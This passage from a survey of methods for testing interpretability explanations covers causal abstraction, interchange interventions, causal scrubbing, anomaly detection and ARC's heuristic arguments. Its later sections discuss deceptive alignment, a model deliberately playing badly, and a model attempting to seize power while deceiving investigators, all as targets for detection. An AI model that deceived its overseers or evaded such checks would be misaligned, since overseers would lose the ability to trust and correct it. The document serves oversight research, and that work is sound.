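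The condition comes from research on causal models, most of which had nothing to do with neural networks. A causal model is a set of variables, with rules that determine each variable's value from the others. People use such models to work out what would happen if they changed something. The same system can have both a detailed model and a coarse one. For example, one model of the weather might describe the state of the air at millions of points, and another might describe a few large patterns. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a definition of when two such models are consistent, which amounts to the equation above. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added a stricter version, in which each variable in the coarse model corresponds to a separate, non-overlapping group of variables in the detailed one.

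A neural network fits this definition of a causal model, since its nodes are variables and its arithmetic supplies the rules. It is also much easier to study than the weather or an economy because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and change every variable in it with perfect precision.

They also prove that any abstraction of the stricter kind combines three operations. The first drops variables, as the hypothesis about the toy network drops C. The second merges several variables into one, which would be necessary if the check in A were spread over four neurons. The third merges values, so that activations of 1, 2 and 6 all become "yes".

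Merging values makes an explanation shorter and can also make it more accurate. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. For the same reason, "above 3" is a better description of A than the exact number, provided that nothing later in the network depends on that number.

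### Interchange interventions

Writing down the alignment maps for a real network is difficult because nobody knows in advance what the activations mean. Interchange interventions avoid this problem. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates them with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum.

For 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the total is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the total is 15. If the 9 replaces the 4 in the first calculation, the hypothesis predicts a total of 9 + 5 = 14. To test this, the researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6, record the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum, and insert it in the same place during the run on 1, 3 and 5. An output of 14 is evidence that the activation does hold the intermediate sum. The researchers don't need to know how the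 network represents a 9, because they treat whatever activation they record on 4, 5 and 6 as the representation of 9.

This implicit translation fails if two inputs produce the same activation but have different intermediate sums, because the activation would then have to correspond to both sums. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a case where the abstraction doesn't hold.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these experiments in which the network's output equals the predicted one:

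IIA = Pr[ output(G, i) = output(I, ω(i)) ]

where i is an interchange intervention drawn at random. If the replacement activation always comes from the same input that the network is already processing, nothing changes, and IIA is just the rate at which the two give the same output.

IIA can detect differences between a network and a hypothesis that ordinary inputs don't reveal. Suppose the first two inputs to the network that adds A and B are always equal and take the values 0 to 9 equally often. After a swap at A, the network answers "yes" if the swapped-in number and the original one add up to more than 6, while the hypothesis predicts "yes" if either is above 3. They disagree on 12 of the 100 combinations (4 and 2, for example), so IIA for swaps at A is 88%, although the outputs agree on every ordinary input.

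Geiger and colleagues also work through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand to implement it. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. This gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of an input and a replacement for one intermediate result, and 81³ = 531,441 if both intermediate results are replaced separately. They report that the commuting condition held in every case. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm. To find out, they first had to learn a new coordinate system for the activations, using a method called distributed alignment search.

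IIA is weaker than the full commuting condition because it only compares final outputs. Comparing intermediate values would require explicit alignment maps. An IIA of 100% implies a valid causal abstraction if the hypothesis has a single intermediate node, but not if it has several.

### Jenner's framework for any computation

Jenner's *Research agenda* starts from computations in general, so that the same definition covers a network, a sorting program and a Turing machine. A computation has a set of memory states and a function f that takes it from one state to the next. It also needs a rule for when to stop and a way to encode inputs and read off outputs. An abstraction is a function α that maps each memory state m to an abstract state and discards the rest of the information. It is consistent if there is an abstract step f′ such that

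α(f(m)) = f′(α(m))

for every m. One can either take a step and then abstract, or abstract and then take the abstract step.

For a program that counts up by one, the condition holds if α keeps only the last digit, because the last digit of the next number depends only on the last digit of the current one. The condition fails if α keeps only the first digit. Both 1,000 and 1,999 become "1", but the next numbers are 1,001 and 2,000, so no rule for f′ gives the correct first digit for both.

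Two useless abstractions also pass. One keeps the entire memory state and uses the original step. The other maps every state to the same abstract state, which makes it trivially correct. Jenner's other two requirements are that an abstraction be small, which excludes the first abstraction, and that it help predict the chosen aspects of the output, which excludes the second. He admits that these requirements are vague and that this vagueness hides much of the difficulty of defining a good abstraction.

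One way to make "small" precise is to call abstraction A smaller than abstraction B if A can be calculated from B. Many pairs of abstractions can't be compared this way, so there might have been several minimal ones with no way to choose between them. Jenner showed that there is always exactly one smallest consistent abstraction that contains the required information, but he doesn't think the result matters much.

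It is easy to prove that a smallest consistent and useful abstraction exists when the required information concerns only the output. Let the map α take a memory state, run the rest of the computation from there, and keep the required fact about the result. The next memory state leads to the same result, so α has the same value after every step, and the abstract step can do nothing. Any other abstraction that predicts the fact must contain at least this much information, so no smaller one exists. In the toy network, α takes the raw input (5, 6, 7), runs the whole network and stores "yes". This abstraction is consistent, useful and as small as possible, but it explains nothing because the map performs the whole computation. Jenner concluded that the map has to be simple.

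He also names three limits of the framework.

- The condition is exact, whereas nearly all useful abstractions are "leaky", meaning that a detail they leave out sometimes affects the result. An approximate version would need a distribution over inputs, and the abstract step would probably have to give probabilities for the next state.
- Every abstract step corresponds to exactly one real step. A Turing machine that simulates another one typically needs several steps for each step of the simulated machine, so even this very natural abstraction doesn't fit.
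- The framework covers the problem that networks are too large to understand, but not the problem that lists of weights are a poor format for human readers.

Jenner expected moderate extensions to fix the first two, and was unsure whether the third belonged in the framework. Geiger and colleagues' version already has a way to combine steps. They model bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, as a causal model with separate variables for each pass. They then merge the variables for all passes and keep only the values they settle on, leaving a model that maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one.

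The first limit is more serious. A commenter on *Research agenda* argued that any theory of abstraction should mainly be about leaks and the trouble they cause, and estimated that a safety result requiring exact commuting had about a 20% chance of being useful. Jenner agreed that almost every abstraction people use in practice will leak. He still thought the exact case was a sensible place to start, since some of the hard problems, such as finding abstractions efficiently, already occur there.

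### Checking one step at a time

Jenner's condition concerns a single step, while IIA and causal scrubbing look at the final output, which may be many steps after the swap. A *locally consistent abstraction* brings the single-step test to networks. For every node X of the hypothesis graph apart from the inputs, it requires

τ_X(g_X(p)) = f_X(τ(p))

where p stands for the activations that feed into the matching node of the network, g_X is the calculation the network performs on them, and f_X is the rule that the hypothesis gives for X. In the toy network, the test for D takes the activations of A and B, computes D from them and translates the result. It compares this with the result of translating A and B first and then checking for at least one "yes". What the network later does with D plays no part in this test.

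The test needs explicit alignment maps because it compares intermediate values. Researchers can train these maps instead of supplying them, and the hypothesis passes if some set of maps satisfies the equations. They have to fix only the map for the final output in advance, and it must leave the output unchanged. Otherwise, a map could turn every output into the same value, and the hypothesis could pass without predicting anything.

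If the equations held exactly for all possible inputs, the hypothesis would also be a full causal abstraction, because a computation is correct if each of its steps is correct. In practice, researchers test on a limited dataset and tolerate small errors, so the result can depend on which activations they use. In the dataset where the first two numbers are always equal, the network that adds A and B passes if both activations come from the same input. If they come from different inputs, A can be 1 while B is −2, and the test reveals the mistake.

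The time this test takes grows in proportion to the size of the graphs, as does the time for a single interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing can take exponentially longer because of treeification. But IIA could also include exponentially many combinations of swaps. A modest random sample of them is probably enough, but nobody has established how much it misses. For locally consistent abstractions, the extra time goes into training the maps. A correct hypothesis can also fail because training didn't find a map that exists.

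### Explanations that some methods accept and others reject

In practice the methods probably agree most of the time. But each accepts some explanations that another rejects, so none is a stricter version of the rest.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Locally consistent abstraction | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented circuit that doesn't affect the output | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
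| Names only one of two identical circuits | rejects | rejects | often accepts | rejects |
| Keeps the whole input and computes nothing | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Describes a chaotic simulation at lower precision | very large error | very large error | small error | very large error |

A method that checks only outputs can accept a hypothesis containing a circuit the network doesn't have. The extreme case is a network whose output never changes. A hypothesis graph can then contain an elaborate algorithm that ends in the same constant, and the method accepts it because swaps leave the output unchanged in both the network and the graph. The same can happen with part of any hypothesis if that part has no effect on the final result. A penalty for complexity would remove many of these invented circuits, but it is unclear whether it would remove all of them.

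Suppose a network averages the outputs of two identical circuits, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and we test a hypothesis that includes only the first circuit. If an experimenter swaps a 1 into the first circuit while the second still outputs 0, the network outputs ½, but the hypothesis predicts 1. Causal scrubbing also detects this problem, because it runs the second circuit on a random input. The step-by-step test can miss it, because when all the activations come from a single input, the two circuits always agree and their average equals the first circuit's output.

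In one possible hypothesis, every node passes on the entire input. Two different inputs then never have the same value at any node, so causal scrubbing cannot swap anything and the network keeps its full performance. An automatic search that used only the causal scrubbing score would therefore gain nothing by moving beyond this hypothesis. Abstraction-based methods also compare the network with the values that the hypothesis graph computes, and this graph never computes an answer.

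A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in its position soon become large. A network might simulate it with 64-bit numbers, while a hypothesis describes exactly the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the step-by-step test, which adds up the local errors, gives a small total. The other methods let the rounding errors grow through the rest of the simulation, and if it runs for long enough, they count the explanation as completely wrong.

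Most people would say the 32-bit version is an excellent account of how the network works, although it is useless for predicting the pendulum's position after a long time. This gives some support to the commenter who wanted leaks at the centre of the theory. The methods give different results for the pendulum because they measure small errors differently, and a theory of exact commuting doesn't specify which measure to use.

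The step-by-step test for locally consistent abstractions also accepts some claims that depend on the choice of inputs. A node may have the same value on every input in the dataset but come from a complicated calculation that would give different values on other inputs. The test can accept the claim that this node is constant. The other methods sometimes reject it, because a swap earlier in the network can produce activations that never occur on ordinary data, and these methods track the effects through the later steps.

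Causal scrubbing has one advantage over all the other methods because treeification lets it mix activations from more inputs at once than the ordinary graph allows. Suppose B feeds both C and D, and C also feeds D. In the ordinary graph, D depends on at most two inputs at a time, one through B and one through C. In the treeified version, the copy of B that feeds C can run on a third input. This may expose an error that no interchange intervention on the ordinary graph would reveal.

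### Why single swaps are not enough

Early papers on interchange interventions changed one node of the hypothesis graph at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when several nodes change together. For example, a network might have only five intermediate nodes, each of which checks whether the input is from 5 to 10, and output the majority's answer. Changing any one of these nodes doesn't change the output, because the other four still form a majority.

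According to a false hypothesis, nodes 1 and 2 check only whether the input is at least 5, nodes 3 and 4 check only whether it is at most 10, and node 5 checks both. Under this hypothesis, the network answers "yes" if at least four of the five nodes do. This procedure gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. For example, 7 gets five "yes" answers, while 1 and 18 get two each.

The hypothesis also passes every test that swaps one node. The network's answer never changes, because the other four nodes still form a majority. The answer predicted by the hypothesis doesn't change either, because losing one "yes" for 7 still leaves four, and gaining one for 1 or 18 makes only three. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about four of the five nodes.

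Two simultaneous swaps are enough to show that the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the network runs on input 7, but nodes 1 and 2 take their values from input 1. The hypothesis predicts three "yes" outputs and therefore a final "no". In the network, however, three of the five nodes still output "yes", which is a majority, so the final output is "yes". Later versions of the method allow several swaps at once and reject the hypothesis.

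Causal scrubbing rejects it as well. Suppose the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally common, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Only 7 gets a "yes", so the network's average output is 1/3.

1. If the reference input is 1, nodes 1 and 2 can only run on inputs below 5, and 1 is the only one. Both answer "no". Node 5 runs on 1 or 18 and also answers "no". That makes three, so the output is 0.
2. If the reference input is 18, nodes 3 and 4 can only run on 18, and node 5 runs on 1 or 18. These three answer "no", and the output is again 0.
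3. If the reference input is 7, nodes 1 and 2 can each run on 7 or 18, and nodes 3 and 4 on 1 or 7. Each of these four nodes answers "yes" half the time. Node 5 can only run on 7, so it always answers "yes".

In the third case, the network needs at least two more "yes" answers from the four uncertain nodes. Of their 16 equally likely combinations, 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 provide them. The scrubbed expectation is

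⅓ · 0 + ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ · 11/16 = 11/48 ≈ 0.23

This is clearly below 1/3, so the test detects the error.

### How strict should the test be?

One could accept only explanations that pass every method, or test the full commuting condition on a treeified graph. Jenner doubts that this is always desirable, because the methods have different aims. Causal scrubbing and IIA are meant to reject an explanation that leaves out any mechanism relevant to the behaviour. Locally consistent abstractions require an explanation to be sufficient to produce the output and to contain no mechanism that the network lacks.

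The duplicated circuits show how hard it is to choose between these aims. The two circuits agree on every actual input, and either one accounts for the output. The second only makes a difference if someone interferes with the first. A researcher who plans to edit the network needs to know about both, since editing one would leave the other unchanged. If the researcher only wants to explain the network's outputs on a certain dataset, an explanation with one circuit is less obviously incomplete. Jenner says he is confused about what "important for the output" should mean in that case.

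### Is causal scrubbing a kind of causal abstraction?

A commenter under Redwood's post remarked on its similarity to the Stanford work, and someone replied that the two were rather different algorithms for a related problem. Jenner disagreed, seeing them as two implementations of the same idea because both test a hypothesis graph by replacing activations. *Research agenda* tentatively suggests that one could write causal scrubbing as a commuting condition, although Jenner had not yet done so. He later moved closer to the view that the algorithms differ. He had thought that causal scrubbing performed only a subset of the possible interchange interventions, but treeification allows some that the Stanford method doesn't.

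Geiger and colleagues (2025) present many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing, as cases of causal abstraction. They can include so many because the commuting condition leaves open the choice of hypothesis graph and interventions. They represent an ordinary test of a model's behaviour as a graph with two nodes, the input and the output. For an ablation study, they add a third node that records whether the experimenter has ablated the part being studied. No node represents the information that part carries, so, as they acknowledge, an ablation study can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

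Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing in the same way, using the three-node graph. The hypothesis under test, with its variables A′, B′ and D′, cannot be the simplified model because causal scrubbing never intervenes on it, so there are no matching pairs of interventions to compare. The graph's switch records whether the network has been scrubbed, and the commuting condition requires only that the behaviour stays the same when the switch is on. All hypotheses about a given behaviour share this graph and differ only in which swaps count as turning the switch on.

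Causal scrubbing is therefore a special case, but in a weak sense. Passing the test supports the claim that a certain set of swaps leaves the behaviour intact, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network. The translation also differs slightly from the original. Geiger and colleagues compare outputs one input at a time, while Redwood Research compared averages, so the false hypotheses that passed because their errors cancelled would fail in Geiger and colleagues' version.

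A member of the Redwood team who responded to Jenner's later analysis thought that some of the differences between causal scrubbing and causal abstraction were superficial. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should change nothing, but the researcher didn't consider this restriction essential, though nobody had yet written up a version without it. The researcher saw a deeper difference in how swaps are chosen. Causal scrubbing specifies how often each kind of swap should occur, whereas causal abstraction leaves this to the user.

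They also disagreed about treeification. Jenner had described it as the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods. The Redwood researcher valued it mainly because it allows more precise hypotheses, such as that a head in the first layer matters only for one particular head in the second.

The hardest point to settle was whether researchers may rewrite the network. Redwood's method encourages this, because there is no reason to think that attention heads are the natural units. Jenner objected that if any rewriting is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. The Redwood researcher answered that the graph is a means of representing causal relationships and dividing the problem into pieces that are easier to search and reason about, rather than the end goal, and that it may be better to think of a hypothesis as a prediction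 about behaviour. The researcher did agree that some applications require limits on rewriting. For example, a method that relies on the network storing a certain fact only once can't allow a rewriting that makes several copies of it.

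## What the automated explanations would be used for

How strictly researchers should test an explanation, and how freely they may rewrite the network before the test, depend on what the explanation is for. Redwood and Jenner both had two kinds of use in mind. A person could read the explanation to learn something about the network, or another program could use it without anyone having to read it.

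### Explanations for people

The most obvious use is to check the work of human researchers. A standard test would make it easier to run interpretability projects on a large scale, which Redwood Research thought could be particularly important shortly before an AI powerful enough to transform society is deployed. The score can also guide an automated search through a space of hypotheses that people have specified. Redwood had tried this and experimented with a version of causal scrubbing that suits it better, in which a hypothesis gives each swap a probability instead of allowing or forbidding it. This allows small changes to the hypothesis, so gradient descent, the method that trains networks, can search for better ones. Redwood had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses into one.

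Redwood also proposed training AI models to write explanations that score well and that people can understand. A model rewarded only for the score might write accurate explanations that people can't follow, so the training would have to reward clarity too.

Jenner wants to search mechanically for abstractions that people can understand. He compares this to learning how the Linux kernel works. One would start by finding out what the modules are and how they interact, rather than by reading the source code from top to bottom. A good abstraction of a network would provide the same kind of overview. The Stanford AI Lab has similar aims. A complete and perfectly accurate record of a network's arithmetic is already available, but it doesn't show whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

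All of this assumes that explanations people can understand exist. Redwood thought that much of what powerful AI systems do might be irreducibly complex, or that understandable explanations might exist but be impractical to find. This was a large part of why it was interested in uses that don't require a person to understand the explanation.

### Explanations for programs

Software engineers already use abstractions that nobody reads. Suppose a program squares a number and then takes the square root of the result. A checking tool can track only the signs. The square of any number is zero or positive, so the tool can certify, without testing any inputs, that the program never takes the root of a negative number. *Research agenda* cites such techniques, called abstract interpretation, as a precedent. Jenner doesn't expect anyone to formally verify the most important properties of neural networks,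 although researchers have written compact proofs of performance for very small networks. He thinks the ideas behind abstract interpretation may still apply.

In AI safety, the best-known problem of this kind is *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a network to report information it holds internally when people can't check the answer. In the usual example, a network predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and hangs a picture of it in front of the lens. The network may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, but its training rewarded only correct predictions about the camera, which still shows a diamond. According to Redwood, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to solve ELK by searching for objects similar to causal scrubbing explanations and using their properties to train the network.

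Redwood also wanted to detect *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Suppose a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong model usually behave alike. A program could search for an explanation of why. If the strong model behaves well for a different reason than the weak one, the structure of the explanation might reveal this even if nobody can understand its content.

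A related use is training against failures too rare to find by testing. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model misbehaves and train it to behave well on them. This doesn't work if they can't find such inputs. In *relaxed adversarial training*, developers could instead use an argument, based on the model's internals, that the model would misbehave under some condition. Redwood hoped that an improved version of causal scrubbing could judge such arguments mechanically.

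### Mechanistic anomaly detection, step by step

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposed way to catch the thief in the ELK example. It flags an input if the network's output arises from a different mechanism than it did on trusted inputs.

A toy version of the vault network has three nodes. Node A detects whether the diamond is in the vault, and node C detects whether a picture is in front of the lens. Node D predicts that the camera will show a diamond if at least one of A and C is "yes". The trusted dataset consists of days on which guards opened the vault and looked. Nobody hung up a picture on any of those days, so C was always "no".

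1. A program searches for an explanation of D's output on the trusted days. It finds a hypothesis graph in which D depends only on A. This passes causal scrubbing, since replacing C's activation with the one from another trusted day changes nothing.
2. On a new day, the diamond is gone and the picture is up. A is "no", C is "yes", and D predicts that the camera will show a diamond.
3. According to the explanation, C doesn't matter. The program therefore keeps A's activation but takes C's from a random trusted day, when it was "no". D now predicts that the camera won't show a diamond.
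4. This contradicts the network's real output, so the explanation doesn't account for it, and the program flags the day as anomalous.

The formal explanation determines which activations the program keeps and which it replaces, so nobody has to know that C detects pictures, or even look at the hypothesis graph.

The method only works if the explanation is small enough. A hypothesis that D depends on both A and C would also pass on the trusted days. The program would then keep C's activation on the new day, get the same output as the network, and flag nothing. A researcher who wanted to understand the network would prefer this more complete hypothesis, but the detector needs one that includes only the mechanisms required to explain the network's behavior on the trusted data.

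A flag also shows only that the mechanism is new. If the guards installed a second camera and the network interpreted the images with a different part of itself, the program might flag a safe vault. And if the network predicted the camera's image the same way for a diamond and a picture of one, the program would have no difference to detect.

The toy example is easy because each node gives a yes or no answer and the explanation is exact. The idea remains vague for real networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The author thinks it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside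 while it studies why networks perform well.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Proofs are too demanding for large networks, so ARC works with *heuristic arguments*, which are formal but open to revision. These arguments make estimates using the *presumption of independence*, which treats two things as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

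In the toy network from the earlier sections, D outputs "yes" if at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. Suppose each number takes the values 0 to 9 equally often. Each is then above 3 with probability 0.6, and if they are independent,

P(yes) ≈ 1 − 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.84

Now suppose the two numbers are always equal. The second number then adds nothing, so the estimate drops to 0.6. The first argument was defeasible in Redwood's sense because a new fact could overturn it. In this approach, an explanation supplies the facts that correct the default estimate.

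ARC wants these estimates to be *mechanistic*, a word it admits it can't yet define formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate comes from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. If the network reads 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. Someone who relied on sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator without further information would count only what it had checked, and answer

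100 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0001

If the network really does always output 1, ARC argues that there must be a short explanation of why. The estimator needs that explanation before it can conclude anything about the remaining inputs. This requirement seems perverse for such a network, but it makes more sense for a model that might be behaving well only on the inputs people are likely to test.

The benefit is clearest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three events occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million. ARC would like to train a model to reduce such an estimate, so that developers could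 make a failure less likely without having seen an example of it.

These explanations are meant for computers rather than people, and ARC expects that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reader asks what this would mean for a chess program. The explanation should allow a computer to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take, but it wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, this would show up as a lower estimated chance of winning in those games, not as a verbal description. Similarly, if a model began an attempt to seize power, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong should jump. That fails if the model can also deceive the investigators,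 so the estimate is useful only if the investigation would uncover the problem.

### What ARC has achieved so far

In 2025, ARC gave itself a concrete standard, the *matching sampling principle*. According to this conjecture, there is a mechanistic estimator for every network design that does at least as well as random sampling, provided it receives a suitable explanation:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

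M is the network, θ its parameters and π the explanation, which may be about as long as θ. G is the estimate. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random runs, and the estimator may take roughly as long as those runs would. For ε = 0.01, that is the time for 10,000 runs.

The input has two parts, c and x, to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation π could contain the answer. With two parts, c specifies a randomly chosen question about the network, and the estimator has to estimate the average over x for that c. The explanation is generally too short to contain the answers to all the possible questions.

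π is useful only if it can be found, so ARC also conjectures that an algorithm could build it while observing the training process, in about the time that training takes. If both took equally long, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers acceptable for avoiding catastrophe. Another reason to observe training is that inspecting the finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

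ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running the network. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC calls the result part of the "base case", by analogy with a proof by induction. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the method.

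The real goal is to explain trained networks, where progress has been much more limited. As of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on MLPs with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) provides tiny trained networks as test cases. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, these networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

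In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. ARC expects mechanistic estimates to be most valuable for this kind of problem. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the internals of transformers with one to four layers did better than plain random sampling, but worse than more sophisticated sampling methods that treat the model as a black box.

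*A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC has no general way to find the structure that training adds to a network, write it down, or use it in an estimate. The author says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Most existing results also assume that inputs are random numbers, whereas a language model receives text from an unknown distribution. ARC had only recently turned that problem into specific technical questions. Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the outcome to be avoided, which the author considers the most neglected part of the plan.

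*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of limited length can't cover everything, so the search for explanations needs a way to choose which facts to include. One defence is that ordinary training seems to face the same problem. A network doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, but it evidently can learn when to replace them with a theory. A search for explanations might be able to do the same. The analogy offers some hope, but training reduces a known measure of error, and ARC lacks the right measure for explanations.

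Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He calls the project a backup plan in case ordinary alignment methods fail, and estimates a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

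### Jenner's goals and what became of them

Jenner saw much the same uses for automated explanations as Redwood did, and described both programmes as attempts to automate interpretability. Redwood started with a test for explanations that someone else had proposed, whereas Jenner wanted a theory that would determine all the possible abstractions of a computation and which of them are useful for a given purpose, and then an algorithm to find them. He was less sure than Redwood where this should lead. He listed readable explanations and anomaly detection as possible goals, and said he wouldn't be shocked if his work simply turned into anomaly detection.

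Jenner wanted to survey many types of abstraction before studying any one in depth. Most interpretability research isolates a circuit and ignores the rest of the network. Another option is to divide the whole network into modules. For a chess network, one module might suggest moves and another evaluate positions, and this description could be useful without explaining how either one works. He suspected there were other types nobody had thought of, but listed this as a key uncertainty.

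He described three possible outcomes:

- The best would be a general and efficient algorithm that finds good abstractions of any computation.
- He thought it more likely that the general problem would prove very hard in some cases. Researchers could still define it precisely, and then either write special algorithms for the important cases or rely on a general optimisation method that works well enough.
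- A full definition of a good abstraction might be out of reach, but the attempt could still suggest new interpretability techniques.

Jenner worried that abstraction might be too messy for a neat theory, or that a successful theory would only lead researchers to do what they were already doing. For an eventual experiment, he suggested compiling a known program into a transformer and checking whether an algorithm could recover the program's abstractions. When he published the agenda, he had worked on it for about two months and had nothing to implement.

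When Shlegeris later wrote that there had been little follow-up to causal scrubbing, another researcher replied that Jenner's closely related agenda was still under active development. The results so far are a proof that a unique smallest abstraction exists and a detailed comparison of causal scrubbing with the abstraction-based methods, neither of which is an algorithm for finding good abstractions. The comparison is useful to anyone who has to choose a test, and locally consistent abstractions are a new technique of the sort Jenner hoped for in the third outcome.

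### Why not train a simpler substitute?

Jenner raises a basic objection to his own project, which is that an explanation may not need to match what happens inside a neural network if the aim is to predict its behaviour well. A short Python program guaranteed to behave almost exactly like the network would be very useful, even if it used a completely different algorithm.

His answer is the hypothesis that, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most tractable way to get a robust approximation of the behaviour. He admits that his only justification is that this seems plausible and appears to hold in some examples.

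It is easy to train a simpler model to imitate a network on a narrow set of inputs, but nothing guarantees that the two will agree elsewhere. In the vault example, suppose the door was locked on every trusted day when the diamond was there, and open on every day when it wasn't. A substitute could then predict the network's output perfectly from the door alone. Now the thief comes through a tunnel, leaves the door locked and hangs up the picture. The network predicts a diamond on camera because of the picture, and the substitute predicts one because of the door. Their outputs agree, so comparing them gives no warning. The mechanistic detector does give a warning, because it reads the network's node A, which registers that the diamond is gone.

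Jenner also states the hypothesis as a conjecture that a short proof that two circuits always give the same output will usually work by showing that they are built in much the same way. He wouldn't be surprised if any precise version turned out to be false. Sorting looks like an exception, at least at the level of individual steps. Quicksort and mergesort work quite differently, but it is easy to prove that both return a sorted list and therefore always agree. That proof relies on "sorted" being a compact definition of the right answer. Nobody has such a definition for most of what a language model does, so this kind of proof may rarely be available for the networks that matter.

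ARC's experiments so far support both sides. Calculating from the weights gave better estimates than sampling for wide random networks, but the best black-box methods did better for the rare outputs of small transformers. Jenner's hypothesis is about what is feasible in practice, so the second result counts against it for now, although better ways of using the internals could change that.

### Training a network to have the right structure

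Abstraction-based methods also offer a way to avoid searching for an explanation. The Stanford researchers had found that the number of possible explanations was astronomically large, because a variable in the hypothesis graph may correspond to any set of activations in the network. A single layer of GPT-2 Small produces 768 activations at each position in the text, which can form 2⁷⁶⁸ sets, or more than 10²³¹. The researchers used other tools to guess which explanations were promising.

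*Interchange intervention training*, or IIT, reverses the procedure. Researchers choose the hypothesis graph and the correspondence in advance, then train the network to fit them. For the Stanford network that adds three numbers, ordinary training would give it 1, 3 and 5 and reward the answer 9. IIT adds training on interchange interventions. It takes the activation that should hold 4 + 5 from another run, inserts it in place of the one that should hold 1 + 3, and rewards the answer 14. The training signal passes through both runs, so the network learns both to store the sum in the chosen place and to use it from there. It also keeps learning the task from ordinary examples.

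After this training, researchers can describe the network in the terms they chose, at least for the swaps it was trained on. This could be valuable if a system has to follow a certain procedure for safety or fairness. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found networks that gave the right answer on every ordinary test but failed interchange interventions, so correct behaviour doesn't ensure that a network follows the intended procedure.

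IIT can't explain an existing network that must stay unchanged. It also requires someone to know a suitable algorithm. An algorithm for adding three numbers is easy to write down, but nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a language model.

The hypothesis graph can also be a neural network instead of a program written by a person. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Wu and colleagues added IIT to the usual procedure, using the large network as the hypothesis graph, so that the small one had to match some of the large one's internal states as well as its outputs. The small network became better at predicting text and did better on two sets of language tasks, though the researchers called these results preliminary. The results fit Jenner's hypothesis that matching internal states helps, but they measure how well the small network does its tasks,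 not how closely it follows the large one on unfamiliar inputs.

Another experiment by the same group is less favourable to his view. The researchers trained substitutes for existing models and tested them on CEBaB, a benchmark for comparing explanation methods. Some substitutes learned only from changes to the input, while others used IIT to place particular concepts in particular internal states. Both kinds achieved the best results then known, so a substitute could do very well on this benchmark without any constraint on its internal structure.

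## Search algorithms that look for explanations

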